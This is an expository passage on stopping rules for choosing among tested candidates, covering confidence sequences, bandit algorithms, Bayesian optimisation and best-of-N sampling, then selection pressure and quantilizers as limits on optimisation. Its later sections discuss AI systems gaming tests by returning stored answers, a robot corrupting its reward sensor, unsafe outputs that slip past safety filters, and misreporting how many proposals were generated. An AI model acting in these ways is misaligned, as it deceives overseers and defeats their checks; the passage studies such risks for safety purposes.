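Four of the date-conversion programs, A, B, C and D, have true pass rates of 0.92, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.60. Both ε and δ are 0.05, so the tester may recommend A or B, but not C or D. Each program gets a confidence sequence with an error probability of δ/4, or 0.0125, so all four sequences hold at all times with probability at least 95 percent.

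Kaufmann and Garivier sort the standard procedures into two families. One eliminates candidates in rounds:

1. Test every remaining program once.
2. Drop any program whose upper limit is no higher than the leader's lower limit.
3. Stop when the leader's lower limit is within ε of every remaining rival's upper limit. Otherwise, start another round.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the observed pass rates always equal the true ones. (In a real run the observed rates would vary, and so would the number of tests.) After 187 rounds the margin is 0.16, so A's lower limit and D's upper limit are both 0.76, and the tester drops D. The tester drops C after 1,388 rounds, when the margin is 0.06. After 2,492 rounds the margin is 0.045, which puts A's lower limit at 0.875 and B's upper limit at 0.925. These are 0.05 apart, so the tester stops and recommends A.

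The other family uses the intervals to choose what to test as well. Its best-known member is LUCB (for "lower and upper confidence bounds"), which Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues introduced in 2012:

1. Find the leader, which is the program with the highest observed pass rate.
2. Find the most threatening rival, which is the one with the highest upper limit.
3. Stop if the leader's lower limit is within ε of that rival's upper limit. Otherwise, test both programs once more and go back to the start.

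D is a contender only while its interval is very wide, so LUCB tests it just 43 times in this example. It tests C 302 times, B 2,328 times and A 2,673 times. At the end, B, C and D all have upper limits of about 0.927, and A has a lower limit of about 0.877.

These rules are safe as long as every interval contains its program's true value. The leader's true value is then at least its lower limit, which is at least any rival's upper limit minus ε. That rival's true value can't exceed its upper limit, so the leader's true value is at most ε below any rival's. The same argument works for any other way of choosing which program to test next.

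### Weighing two explanations

Both procedures are more cautious than they need to be. They allow for A's score being too high by its full margin while B's is too low by its full margin, but two errors that large are much less likely in the same run than one.

The generalised likelihood ratio rule considers the two scores together. It asks how much better the results fit the observed pass rates than they fit any set of pass rates at which the leader would be a wrong answer. Jourdan, Degenne and Kaufmann (2023), in *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond*, work out the rule for near-best certificates. For results between 0 and 1, the evidence that the leader a is within ε of a rival b comes to

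$$Z_b = \frac{2(\hat p_a - \hat p_b + \varepsilon)^2}{1/N_a + 1/N_b},$$

where Nₐ and N_b are the numbers of tests so far. This is a log-likelihood ratio under a bell-curve model of the scores, though the guarantee doesn't need the scores to follow a bell curve. The tester stops when Z_b reaches a threshold for every rival. With n candidates and t tests in all, the threshold is

$$c = 2\,C\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{n-1}{\delta}\right) + 4\ln\left(4 + \ln\tfrac{t}{2}\right),$$

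where C(x) is a function close to x + ln x when x is large. In the four-program example, c is about 17.

Suppose A and B have had 1,000 tests each, C 200 and D 50. Then Z is 8.1 for B, 9.6 for C and 13.0 for D. All three are below the threshold of 17, and the evidence is weakest against B. Jourdan and colleagues therefore test either A or B next, choosing the one that keeps A's and B's shares of the tests near a target. With the most efficient shares, all three rivals reach the threshold together after about 4,640 tests.

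The table compares the methods, including the naive one from the start, on the assumption that observed and true pass rates agree.

| Program (true pass rate) | Naive | Elimination | LUCB | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.92) | 4,061 | 2,492 | 2,673 | 2,130 |
| B (0.88) | 4,061 | 2,492 | 2,328 | 2,098 |
| C (0.80) | 4,061 | 1,388 | 302 | 344 |
| D (0.60) | 4,061 | 187 | 43 | 64 |
| Total | 16,244 | 6,559 | 5,346 | 4,636 |

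The likelihood ratio's advantage looks small here because its threshold is more cautious. Garivier and Kaufmann ran a fairer comparison on four candidates with true values of 0.50, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.40. The task was to find the exact best with δ at 0.1. An elimination procedure that compared separate intervals took 9,590 tests on average over 3,000 runs. Replacing only its elimination test with a likelihood ratio test cut that to 4,516. A version of LUCB took 8,437.

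A threshold of 17 seems enormous for 95 percent confidence, because it means that the results fit the observed pass rates about 24 million times better than the alternative. The threshold is this high partly because the rule has to hold at every moment, against every rival and for any order of testing. But the proofs probably also make it higher than necessary. In their simulations, Garivier and Kaufmann found that even a threshold of ln((ln t + 1)/δ), which no theorem supported, was too cautious. In the example above, that threshold would be about 5, and the tester could stop after less than a third of the tests.

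### The fewest tests that could be enough

How much further could a cleverer procedure go? Garivier and Kaufmann's lower bound answers this for the task of finding the exact best candidate, with no tolerance. Every procedure with error probability δ satisfies

$$\text{expected number of tests} \ \ge\ T^*(p) \times \mathrm{kl}(\delta, 1-\delta).$$

The second factor depends only on δ. It measures how much evidence the tester needs, and equals (1 − 2δ)·ln((1 − δ)/δ), which is 2.65 for δ = 0.05 and close to ln(1/δ) when δ is small. The first factor, the characteristic time, depends only on the true values and measures how many tests it takes to collect one unit of evidence:

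$$\frac{1}{T^*(p)} = \max_{w}\ \min_{p'}\ \sum_{a=1}^{n} w_a\, d(p_a, p'_a).$$

Here d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) is the average evidence that one test gives against a pass rate of y when the true rate is x.

The formula describes a game. The tester first decides what share wₐ of the tests each program will get. An opponent who knows the shares then chooses false values p′ that make some other program the best and are as hard as possible to tell from the true values. The tester therefore has to choose shares that make even the opponent's best choice as easy as possible to tell from the true values.

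If A and B are the only programs, the opponent's best move is to claim that both have a pass rate of about 0.90, with B's slightly higher, because changing both rates a little is more convincing than changing one a lot. The tester's best reply is to run 51 or 52 percent of the tests on A. Each test then yields about 0.0022 units of evidence, so collecting 2.65 units takes at least 1,180 tests on average.

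With C and D added, the bound rises only to about 1,230. The best split of tests is roughly 50 percent for A, 47 for B, 3 for C and 0.6 for D. With this split, the opponent's best lies about B, C and D are equally convincing. If one were more convincing, the tester could improve by moving some tests to that program.

The proof extends the coin-swapping argument from Mannor and Tsitsiklis. A sound procedure must choose A at least 95 percent of the time under the real values and at most 5 percent of the time under any of the opponent's false values. It can do both only if its tests distinguish the real values from the false ones, which takes at least 2.65 units of evidence on average. The same tests must provide that much evidence against every set of false values, including the most convincing one.

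The best shares depend on the true values, which the tester doesn't know. Garivier and Kaufmann's procedure, Track-and-Stop, estimates them as it goes:

1. Compute the best shares as if the observed pass rates were the true ones.
2. Test the program that is furthest behind its share. If any program has had fewer than about √t of the t tests so far, test the least-tested program instead.
3. Stop when the likelihood ratio in favour of the leader against every rival is above ln(2t(n − 1)/δ), a threshold proved for pass-or-fail tests.

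Without the exception in step 2, a good program that failed its first few tests might never be tested again.

As δ shrinks, the run gets longer, and the estimated shares settle close to the best ones early in the run. From then on, evidence accumulates at nearly the fastest possible rate, 1/T* per test. The threshold is ln(1/δ) plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of t, so ln(1/δ) makes up nearly all of the threshold when δ is small. The expected number of tests divided by ln(1/δ) therefore approaches T*, the lowest limit any procedure can achieve.

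Ordinary confidence levels are still far from this limit. In the four-program example with δ = 0.05, Track-and-Stop would need about 6,290 tests at its proven threshold, five times the lower bound. With δ = 10⁻²⁰ the ratio falls to about 1.3. The lower bound is also not always achievable. Chen and Li point out that it is too low when δ stays fixed and the gaps between candidates shrink, because it leaves out the extra tests needed when the size of the gaps is unknown.

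### The winner's score and the length of the run

A near-best certificate compares programs with one another. It does not guarantee the winner's observed pass rate, which is usually higher than its true pass rate. If 20 programs all have a true pass rate of 0.85 and each gets 100 tests, the top score will average around 0.91, and the extra 0.06 is luck. Each program's score is unbiased on its own, but a program is more likely to win when its score is too high, so the winner's score is biased upward.

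Stopping on a favourable result adds to the bias. *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping* (2022) simulates a researcher who compares two populations, adding 50 observations from each until the difference is significant. When the true difference was zero, ordinary confidence intervals computed at the end hardly ever contained zero, because the researcher stopped only when the data appeared to rule it out.

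An overseer who wants to know how good the winner is can ask for the lower limit of its confidence sequence. The four sequences hold simultaneously and at all times, so they hold for whichever program wins and whenever the run ends. In the LUCB example, the certificate can state both that A is within 0.05 of the best and that its true pass rate is at least 0.876, with a total error probability of 0.05 for the two statements. Alternatively, the tester can run a fresh batch of tests of predetermined size on the winner alone, much as Li and Cheung's algorithm does, and report only those results.

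The guarantee also doesn't limit how long the run will take. Garivier and Kaufmann's theorem about the stopping rule limits the probability that a procedure both stops and is wrong. A procedure that never stopped would satisfy the theorem, so they prove separately that Track-and-Stop finishes.

Finding the exact best program may take a very long time, however. If B's true pass rate were 0.919 instead of 0.88, finding the better of A and B would take at least 1.6 million tests on average instead of 1,180. The theory excludes exact ties, since they leave no single best program to find. Allowing a tolerance of ε solves the problem, because even tied candidates then need only on the order of 1/ε² tests each. All these figures are averages, and an unlucky run can take longer.

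### When the budget runs out

Suppose the tester in the LUCB example can afford only 2,000 tests. By then A's lower limit is 0.849 and the highest upper limit among its rivals is 0.960. The tester can certify that A is within 0.111 of the best, though not within 0.05, and that its true pass rate is at least 0.849. The confidence is still 95 percent, because a confidence sequence is valid whatever the reason for stopping, including running out of money.

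The tester has to weaken the tolerance here, not the confidence, because the guarantee applies to a δ chosen before testing. A tester who kept the tolerance at 0.05 and reported whatever confidence the results happened to support, say 70 percent, would be choosing δ after testing and again letting luck influence the claim.

Some procedures have a different kind of guarantee for this situation. Jourdan and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that their algorithm's current recommendation is wrong, at any time and for any tolerance. This limit is useful for choosing an algorithm, but it depends on the unknown true values, so the tester can't calculate it for the case at hand and put it in a certificate.

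An interrupted run may not show whether a program meets a fixed bar. If the program's interval runs from 0.66 to 0.78 and the bar is 0.70, the tester should report the interval and say the question is undecided. If more money becomes available later, the tester can keep all the old results and continue testing, because a confidence sequence has no planned end.

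## Certificates that depend on a model of the score

So far, the tester has tried every candidate under comparison. Now suppose the chosen date-conversion program has a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how readily it guesses when a date is ambiguous. Every value of the setting is a candidate, so the tester can't try them all. If the pass rate changes smoothly with the setting, tests at 0.45 and 0.55 are also evidence about 0.50. But the tests can't show how smoothly the pass rate changes between the tested settings, so the certificate has to depend on an assumption about that.

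### Inferring values between the tests

Bayesian optimisation, a common way to tune systems that are expensive to test, states the assumption as a probability model. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives the values at any finite set of settings a joint bell-curve distribution. The tester supplies an average level, a typical spread and a formula for the correlation between the values at two settings x and x′, such as

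$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The length-scale, ℓ, controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Standard formulas use the results so far to produce a prediction and a standard deviation for every untested setting.

Suppose the tester expects, before testing, a pass rate of about 0.80 at every setting, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Long runs of tests then show a rate of 0.85 at settings 0.3 and 0.7. With a length-scale of 0.4, the model predicts a rate of 0.855 at the midpoint, 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the chance that the rate there is above 0.90 is 0.5 percent. With a length-scale of 0.1, the same results give a 19 percent chance. The two results are only 1.4 times as likely under the longer length-scale as under the shorter one, so they hardly help the tester choose a length-scale.

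If the true curve has a narrow peak of 0.95 at 0.5, that peak is more than five standard deviations above the smoother model's prediction. A search that relied on this model could declare the optimum found without testing the best region. Fresh tests at 0.3 and 0.7 would lead to the same mistake, whatever δ is. The model's 95 percent is a degree of belief, like a satisficing agent's confidence. It is an average over all the curves the prior allows, weighted by their prior probabilities.

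### Stopping when simulated curves agree

Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, turns the model into a stopping rule. Let f be the unknown curve and f* its highest value. The search stops and recommends setting x once

$$\Pr\left(f^* - f(x) \le \varepsilon \mid \text{results so far}\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

This probability is hard to calculate because f* depends on the whole curve, so Wilson estimates it by simulation (the Monte Carlo method):

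1. Draw a complete curve at random from the model, given the results so far.
2. Find the highest point of that curve.
3. Check whether the curve's value at x is within ε of it.

The proportion of curves that pass the check estimates the probability that x is good enough. Because this estimate has sampling error, Wilson splits δ in two. If δ is 0.05, one half covers the chance that x isn't good enough even though that probability is above 0.975, and the other half covers the chance that the simulation's estimate is above 0.975 when the true probability is below it.

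The simulation is itself a fixed-bar test. It draws curves in growing batches, starting with 64, until a confidence interval for the proportion excludes 0.975. For most of a search the proportion is far below that, so a few curves are enough to decide against stopping. Deciding to stop takes more curves, and in a search limited to 128 tests, Wilson's settings require 729 even if x passes on every one.

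The simulation has to allow for repeated checks, but the tests don't. If the model is right, a setting with a 97.5 percent probability of being good enough has that probability no matter how often the tester has checked, which is a big advantage over confidence sequences.

Wilson proves that the search eventually stops and, with probability at least 1 − δ under the model, returns a good enough setting. The proof assumes that the search, if run forever, would test points arbitrarily close to every setting. In practice the simulated curves are approximate, and the software may miss a curve's highest point, which makes x look better than it is. Wilson's initial results suggest that these errors are small. In the experiments, Wilson also capped each simulation at 1,000 curves and used the estimate even when the interval was too wide to support the guarantee.

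Wilson ran most searches 100 times and replayed the saved runs under different stopping rules, aiming for 95 percent success. When the curves came from the model, the rule succeeded in 96 to 100 percent of runs. It also succeeded every time at tuning an image classifier, with a median of 17 tests, compared with 64 for each of three other model-based rules. A good enough setting typically turned up by the fifth test, though, and Wilson cautions that this was an easy problem.

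In real use nobody knows the right length-scale, so the software estimates it from the same results. With an estimated length-scale, the success rate on random curves with four settings fell to 88 percent at low noise and 92 percent at higher noise. On Hartmann-6, a standard test function with six settings, it was 64 percent. A third of the runs there overestimated the function's smoothness and settled on a local minimum of −3.20 instead of the global minimum of −3.32. That gap is just outside the tolerance of 0.1, and with a slightly larger tolerance every rule would have reached 95 percent. Wilson recommends priors that favour short length-scales and large variation, or averaging over many possible length-scales. A length-scale that is too short mostly adds tests, while one that is too long can make the certificate wrong.

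### A formula in place of the simulation

*Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) avoids the simulation by calculating a limit on the shortfall. Its rule is for GP-UCB, a search method that always picks the setting with the highest upper limit to test next. The upper limit is the model's prediction plus √β standard deviations, where β grows slowly as the search goes on.

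The older version of the argument relies on the method choosing the setting x with the highest upper limit. The best setting's value is at most its own upper limit, which is at most the upper limit at x. The value at x is at least the lower limit there. The shortfall at x is therefore at most the gap between x's two limits, which is 2√β times the model's standard deviation at x, plus a small allowance for settings between the grid points used in the proof.

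β has to be large because nobody knows where the best setting is, so the upper limits must hold across the whole grid at once. But the past results determine x, so its lower limit has to hold at only one point, and Wang and colleagues replace one of the two √β multipliers with a much smaller one. In one of their examples, with four settings and 20 tests, the multipliers are 10.2 and 3.7. Together with some smaller refinements, this reduces the limit on the shortfall from 0.20 to 0.14.

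The certificate is still hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues ran 50 searches over six settings with the true model supplied, a tolerance of 0.1 and a budget of 512 tests. The new limit fell below the tolerance in 12 searches at the lower noise level and one at the higher level, while the old limit never did. Yet the searches found a good enough setting after about 10 tests on average.

The table gives their results for some of the lower-noise random curves and two standard test functions. Each entry is an average over 50 runs, including those that used up the budget. The percentages are the shares of runs that ended with a good enough setting.

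| Problem | Tests until a good enough setting turned up | Wilson's rule | Wang and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 settings, true model | 6 | 6 tests, 98% | 77 tests, 100% |
| 6 settings, true model | 10 | 14 tests, 96% | 483 tests, 100% |
| 2 settings, estimated model | 9 | 6 tests, 88% | 29 tests, 94% |
| 6 settings, estimated model | 17 | 8 tests, 20% | 124 tests, 72% |
| Hartmann, 3 settings | 47 | 35 tests, 54% | 53 tests, 70% |
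| Levy, 4 settings | 56 | 46 tests, 42% | 49 tests, 42% |

With six settings and an estimated model, Wilson's rule stopped after about half as many tests as the search needed to find anything good enough. The newer rule did much better because it is more cautious and its wide margin happened to offset some of the model's error, but it still fell far short of the 95 percent target. Wilson had reported 100 percent success on the three-setting Hartmann function. Wang and colleagues measured 54 percent for the same rule on that function, using a different search method and a separately fitted model. A success rate measured in one setup may not hold in another.

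A wrong model doesn't always do harm. When Wang and colleagues tested their rule on two-setting problems using a model with the wrong degree of smoothness, all 200 runs ended with a good enough setting.

### Stopping when another sample isn't worth its cost

Stopping rules for language models also predict the scores of untested candidates, but with a different aim. A user can request many responses to one prompt, score each with a reward model (a model trained to predict which responses people prefer) and keep the best. The usual method, best-of-N, fixes the number of responses in advance. Each response gets a single score, and the uncertainty is about the scores of responses that the language model hasn't generated yet.

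Two papers from 2025 decide when to stop by weighing the expected gain from another response against its cost. If K is the number of responses generated, z_K the best score among them and c the cost of each response, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[z_K - cK\right].$$

When the distribution of scores is known, the economist Martin Weitzman's stopping rule is an exact solution. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) describes it through Pandora's Box, a problem in which opening each box costs money and reveals a prize. The rule is to generate responses until one scores at least τ, the score at which the expected improvement from one more response, E[max(v − τ, 0)], equals c, where v is the new response's score.

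This rule can be optimal and still stop at a response far below the best available. Suppose that 99 percent of responses score 0.5, 1 percent score 1, and each response costs 0.01. If the first response scores 0.5, the expected gain from another is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is less than its cost, so the rule stops. It therefore stops 0.5 below the best available response 99 percent of the time. The rule contains no ε or δ for the quality of the answer. The cost of a response determines how far the answer may fall short, and a large but unlikely improvement counts the same as a small, likely one with the same expected gain.

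When the distribution of scores is unknown, the rule has to estimate it while sampling. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that scores follow a bell curve with an unknown average and spread. It generates three responses and estimates both. It then looks up in a precomputed table how much further sampling is worth, given how far the best score lies above the average. If this value is less than the cost, it stops. Otherwise it generates another response and repeats the calculation, up to 32 responses in total.

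Wan and colleagues compared this with always generating 32 responses, using three language models and two reward models. On 120 competition-style maths problems, with the larger reward model, Llama-3.2-3B scored 32.8 percent with an average of 15.8 responses and 33.4 percent with 32. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.0 percent with an average of 6.5 responses and 55.2 percent with 32. Grok-3-Mini scored 94.8 percent with an average of 5.0 responses and 95.5 percent with 32. On 805 general instructions, generating 55 to 88 percent fewer responses lowered the share of answers that an automated judge preferred to a reference answer by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

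Wan and colleagues also show that the system can stop without finding a good response. When asked for a simple proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it stops after three failed attempts with similarly low scores. Under a bell curve, three similar scores suggest a narrow spread, so a much better response looks very unlikely. Stopping is sensible for this request. But if one in ten responses to another prompt were correct, the first three would all be wrong 73 percent of the time. If their scores were similar enough, the system would stop without a correct response, even though 32 attempts would include at least one 97 percent of the time.

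Kalayci and colleagues use a confidence sequence for τ instead, and stop when the best score exceeds the sequence's upper limit. They bound how much less this earns, after costs, than Weitzman's rule would earn if the distribution were known. The tester must know which family the distribution belongs to, because no bound is possible for arbitrary distributions. For exponentially distributed scores, the expected shortfall is at most about one average score, up to logarithmic factors, counting only runs in which the confidence sequence holds. Earning nearly as much as Weitzman's rule doesn't guarantee a near-best response, because the rule itself doesn't guarantee one.

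Their practical version estimates the cutoff score for the top 1 percent of responses and treats every response above it as equally good. This resembles the top-fraction standard, but the cutoff comes from an exponential curve fitted to the better half of the scores, and the paper proves no error probability for it. Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, using 960 stored responses for each combination in 100 random orders. For all but the loosest quality targets, the method needed 15 to 35 percent fewer responses than a fixed N that reached the same average quality. These savings are smaller than BEACON's partly because the comparison is stricter. BEACON's headline savings are relative to 32 responses, which may be more than many prompts need.

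### Allowing for a known misfit

A tester who knows a limit on the model's error can allow for it in the certificate. In linear bandits, a simple case, each candidate has d known features, such as a drug's effects on various proteins, and its true value is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for every candidate, so testing one candidate gives evidence about all of them. The number of tests needed then depends mainly on d, which may be much smaller than the number of candidates.

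Real values are never exactly linear. Suppose each candidate's true value can differ from the best linear formula by up to γ. Even a tester who knew the formula's weights perfectly could then misjudge the difference between two candidates by up to 2γ. If the formula predicts the same value for both, it can't support a tolerance below 2γ, however many tests were used to fit it. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore requires γ to be at most 0.025. To certify a tolerance below 2γ, the tester has to test the close rivals individually, which takes away much of the saving in tests.

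In *Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification*, Réda, Tirinzoni and Degenne (2021) work out the minimum number of tests needed to find the best few candidates exactly. This minimum increases with γ. Once γ is larger than the difference in score between the best and worst candidates, and sometimes sooner, the features no longer reduce the minimum.

The tester also has to choose γ before testing. Réda and colleagues prove that a procedure that is reliable for every misfit up to γ cannot stop early just because the data look linear. It has to rule out all the slightly non-linear explanations, even when the truth is perfectly linear. The amount of testing needed therefore depends on the γ that the tester allows for, even if the actual misfit is much smaller.

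The paper's algorithm, MISLID, takes γ as an input. It fits the values that best match the results while staying within γ of a linear formula, and stops when the evidence against every rival answer passes the lower of two thresholds. One threshold uses the features, but it includes a term, 8γ²t, that grows in proportion to the number of tests, t. The evidence also grows roughly in proportion to t, so when γ is large compared with the gaps between candidates, the evidence never reaches this threshold. MISLID can then stop only by passing the other threshold, which ignores the features and requires about as many tests as evaluating every candidate separately.

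Ignoring the misfit can make the error rate far higher than δ. In one simulation with ten candidates, Réda and colleagues raised the value of the fourth-best far above what its features predicted, which made it the best. A purely linear method with δ at 5 percent then gave the wrong top three in 96 percent of 500 runs. A more cautious stopping threshold, backed by theory, didn't help.

On data about ten possible epilepsy drugs, the misfit was about 0.02 and the gap that mattered was 0.06. MISLID and the linear method both needed roughly a tenth as many tests as LUCB, which ignores the features. On music recommendations for 103 artists, the misfit was 0.21 and the gap was only 0.02, so the linear method's guarantee no longer held. LUCB was too slow to be practical on that data.

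Réda and colleagues calculated these misfits by comparing the linear predictions with the average score of every candidate in the data. A tester who needs a model because most candidates are untested doesn't have those averages, so they have to set γ from earlier experience or an educated guess. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also studies how knowing the misfit in advance affects the number of tests. Its algorithm, LinFACT, lists every candidate within ε of the best, so an overseer could choose a simpler program or a drug with fewer side effects from that list.

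Not knowing which features matter causes a similar problem. *Near Instance Optimal Model Selection for Pure Exploration Linear Bandits* (Zhu, Katz-Samuels and Nowak, 2022) considers a long list of features of which only the first few affect the values, and the tester doesn't know how many. Its algorithm starts to recommend the best candidate after nearly as few tests as it would need if that number were known. But the algorithm can't detect when it has reached that point, so it can't certify its recommendation. The paper gives evidence that this limitation is unavoidable.

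A fixed bar avoids most of these difficulties. The tester can use any model, even a doubtful one, to choose a promising setting, then certify that setting's pass rate using only fresh tests of it. A bad model may lead the tester to waste effort or miss a better setting, but it can't make the certificate less reliable. The tester has to rely on the model only for claims about how much better the other settings could be.

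## Does a stopping guarantee limit how hard a system optimises?

Mild optimisation is based on the hope that a system which stops at "good enough" is unlikely to write a program that cheats on the tests by returning stored answers. This depends on how many proposals the system makes before it stops and where they come from, and the certificate's ε and δ don't determine either of these.

### Selection pressure

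Suppose that one in 100,000 of the programs an AI system writes returns stored answers. A tester who picks one program at random gets a cheating program one time in 100,000. Choosing by test score raises that chance, and the tester would like to know by how much at most. Write B(y) for the probability of output y under the base distribution and P(y) for the probability that the tester ends up with y. The selection pressure is the largest ratio between them:

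$$\max_y \frac{P(y)}{B(y)}.$$

At a pressure of 20, no output is more than 20 times as likely as it was before selection. The same holds for any group of outputs, so the tester gets a cheating program at most 20 times in 100,000. The tester doesn't need to know which programs cheat, or even that cheating is a concern. Block and Polyanskiy (2023) use the same measure in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, calling a distribution σ-smooth if the ratio of new to old probability never exceeds 1/σ.

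Pressure doesn't depend on the amount of testing. Picking the top scorer out of 20 programs has a pressure of at most 20, whether each program gets 100 tests or 5,348. The extra tests only make it more likely that the top scorer really is the best of the 20.

Computing time is also separate from optimisation pressure, although the most common method ties them together. In best-of-N sampling, the only setting is the number of proposals, N, so using more computing time also increases the pressure. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate them with an algorithm that has a second setting, β. It gives each proposal a weight that is zero up to a cutoff score and rises steadily above it, then accepts proposals with probability proportional to their weight. If scores run from 0 to 1, the pressure is at most about 1/β. With β at 0.01, the limit is about 100,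 whether the system generates ten thousand proposals or a million.

A system can also reach a high score under low pressure. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Keeping the best of a thousand proposals yields the better output almost every time, but this only doubles its probability. High pressure can also produce only a small gain. If one program in a million has a pass rate of 0.91 and all the rest have 0.90, accepting only that program gains 0.01 at a pressure of a million.

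### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a kind of agent that keeps the pressure below a chosen limit. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution. The base distribution might be the actions a human could take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. With a top fraction η, the quantilizer's distribution is

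$$Q(y) = \begin{cases} B(y)/\eta & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top fraction } \eta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(If several outputs tie at the cutoff, they share whatever probability is left over, as in the closed-form definition that Turner (2022) gives in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.)

Now let c(y) be any cost that the score leaves out, such as the damage a cheating program does in use. Nobody has to know c, but it must never be negative. Since Q(y) is at most B(y)/η for every output,

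$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{B(y)}{\eta}\,c(y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_B[c].$$

Picking from the top 10 percent therefore causes at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as picking at random from the base distribution, and picking from the top 1 percent causes at most 100 times as much.

Quantilizers are also the best agents with this guarantee, for two reasons:

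1. Any agent that satisfies the inequality for every possible cost must have a pressure of at most 1/η. If it chose some output y with probability above B(y)/η, a cost of 1 on y and 0 on everything else would break the inequality.
2. Under that limit, the way to get the highest average score is to give the best output as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1. That happens exactly when the top fraction η is used up, so the result is a quantilizer.

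A common alternative is to subtract a penalty for improbable actions from the score and then maximise the result. Carey (2019), in *When to Use Quantilization*, points out that this lacks the guarantee, because the agent still tends to settle on a single action, which could do enormous hidden harm.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, work out how much the guarantee helps an agent whose reward signal is sometimes false. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. Suppose that at most 0.1 percent of the situations the robot can reach are corrupt in this way, that it can stay in any of them, and that at least 3.2 percent of all situations have a reward of 0.968 or more. The robot explores everything, then picks at random among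 the situations where the sensor reads at least 0.968. At most about 3.2 percent of those are corrupt, so the average true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises the sensor reading can end up with almost no true reward. Raising the threshold above 0.968 would improve the readings but leave fewer uncorrupted situations to choose from, so a larger share of the choices could be corrupt.

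### A stopping rule that quantilizes

A system can quantilize without ranking all its possible outputs. It only has to draw independent proposals from the base distribution and accept the first one that clears a fixed bar. If a fraction η of proposals clears the bar, the system accepts a given qualifying program y on the first draw with probability B(y), on the second with probability (1 − η)B(y), and so on. The total is

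$$B(y)\left[1 + (1-\eta) + (1-\eta)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{B(y)}{\eta},$$

which is exactly the quantilizer's distribution.

Noisy tests make the cutoff less sharp but don't raise the pressure. If program y passes with probability a(y), the same sum gives B(y)·a(y)/η, where η is now the fraction of all proposals that the tests accept. Since a(y) is at most 1, the pressure is still at most 1/η.

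A stopping rule can limit how hard a system optimises, but the limit depends entirely on how common good-enough programs are. If half of all proposals are good enough, the optimisation pressure is at most 2. If one in a million is, the pressure can reach a million, even though the system stops at the first success. Widening the tolerance, ε, reduces the pressure only because it lets more programs qualify.

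### Counting proposals

When the tester doesn't know where the bar for the top 1 percent lies, the simplest approach is to generate n programs and keep the best. All n miss the top 1 percent with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at n = 299. (The earlier example used 368 because it reserved half of the error probability for noise in the tests.)

Beirami and colleagues give the exact distribution of the result. Let F be the probability that a random proposal scores no higher than y, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, F − G is B(y), and the probability of ending up with y is

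$$F^n - G^n = (F-G)\left(F^{n-1} + F^{n-2}G + \dots + G^{n-1}\right) \le n\,B(y),$$

because each of the n terms in the second bracket is at most 1. Keeping the best of n therefore raises the probability of any output at most n-fold.

Rare outputs with very high scores come close to this limit. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that return the highest-scoring proposal that passes a safety filter. If 1 percent of proposals are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe one, the system returns an unsafe output about 63 percent of the time with 100 proposals and 99 percent of the time with 500. In general, if such proposals occur with probability b, the system returns one with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of proposals, N, reaches ln(1/δ)/b. In the paper's construction, the average errors of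 the filter and the reward model both shrink towards zero as b does, so good average accuracy doesn't prevent the system from returning unsafe outputs.

A similar limit applies to every rule that decides when to stop from the results so far. Let b be the probability that a single proposal is bad, and N the number of proposals the system makes, which may vary from run to run. Then

$$\Pr(\text{the final choice is bad}) \le b \cdot \mathbb{E}[N].$$

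The proof uses an identity named after the statistician Abraham Wald:

1. Whether the system makes a k-th proposal depends only on the earlier proposals and their results. The k-th proposal is a fresh draw, so the probability that the system makes it and it is bad is b·Pr(N ≥ k).
2. Adding this up over all k gives the expected number of bad proposals, b·E[N].
3. The final choice is one of the proposals, so it can be bad only if at least one of them was. The probability of that is no greater than the expected number of bad ones.

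This argument does not depend on the tolerance, the number of tests per program or the method of choosing among the proposals. For a system that accepts the first proposal above a bar, E[N] is 1/η, which again gives the quantilizer's limit. But N must count everything the system generated. If it writes 1,000 programs and presents the fifth as though it had stopped there, N is 1,000.

The table applies the limit to two harms, one that occurs in one in 100,000 proposals and one that occurs in one in 1,000.

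| Rule | Expected proposals | Harm of 1 in 100,000 | Harm of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one proposal at random | 1 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Accept the first above a bar that 1% clear | 100 | at most 0.1% | at most 10% |
| Keep the best of 299 (95% confidence) | 299 | at most 0.3% | at most 30% |
| Keep the best of 688 (99.9% confidence) | 688 | at most 0.7% | at most 69% |
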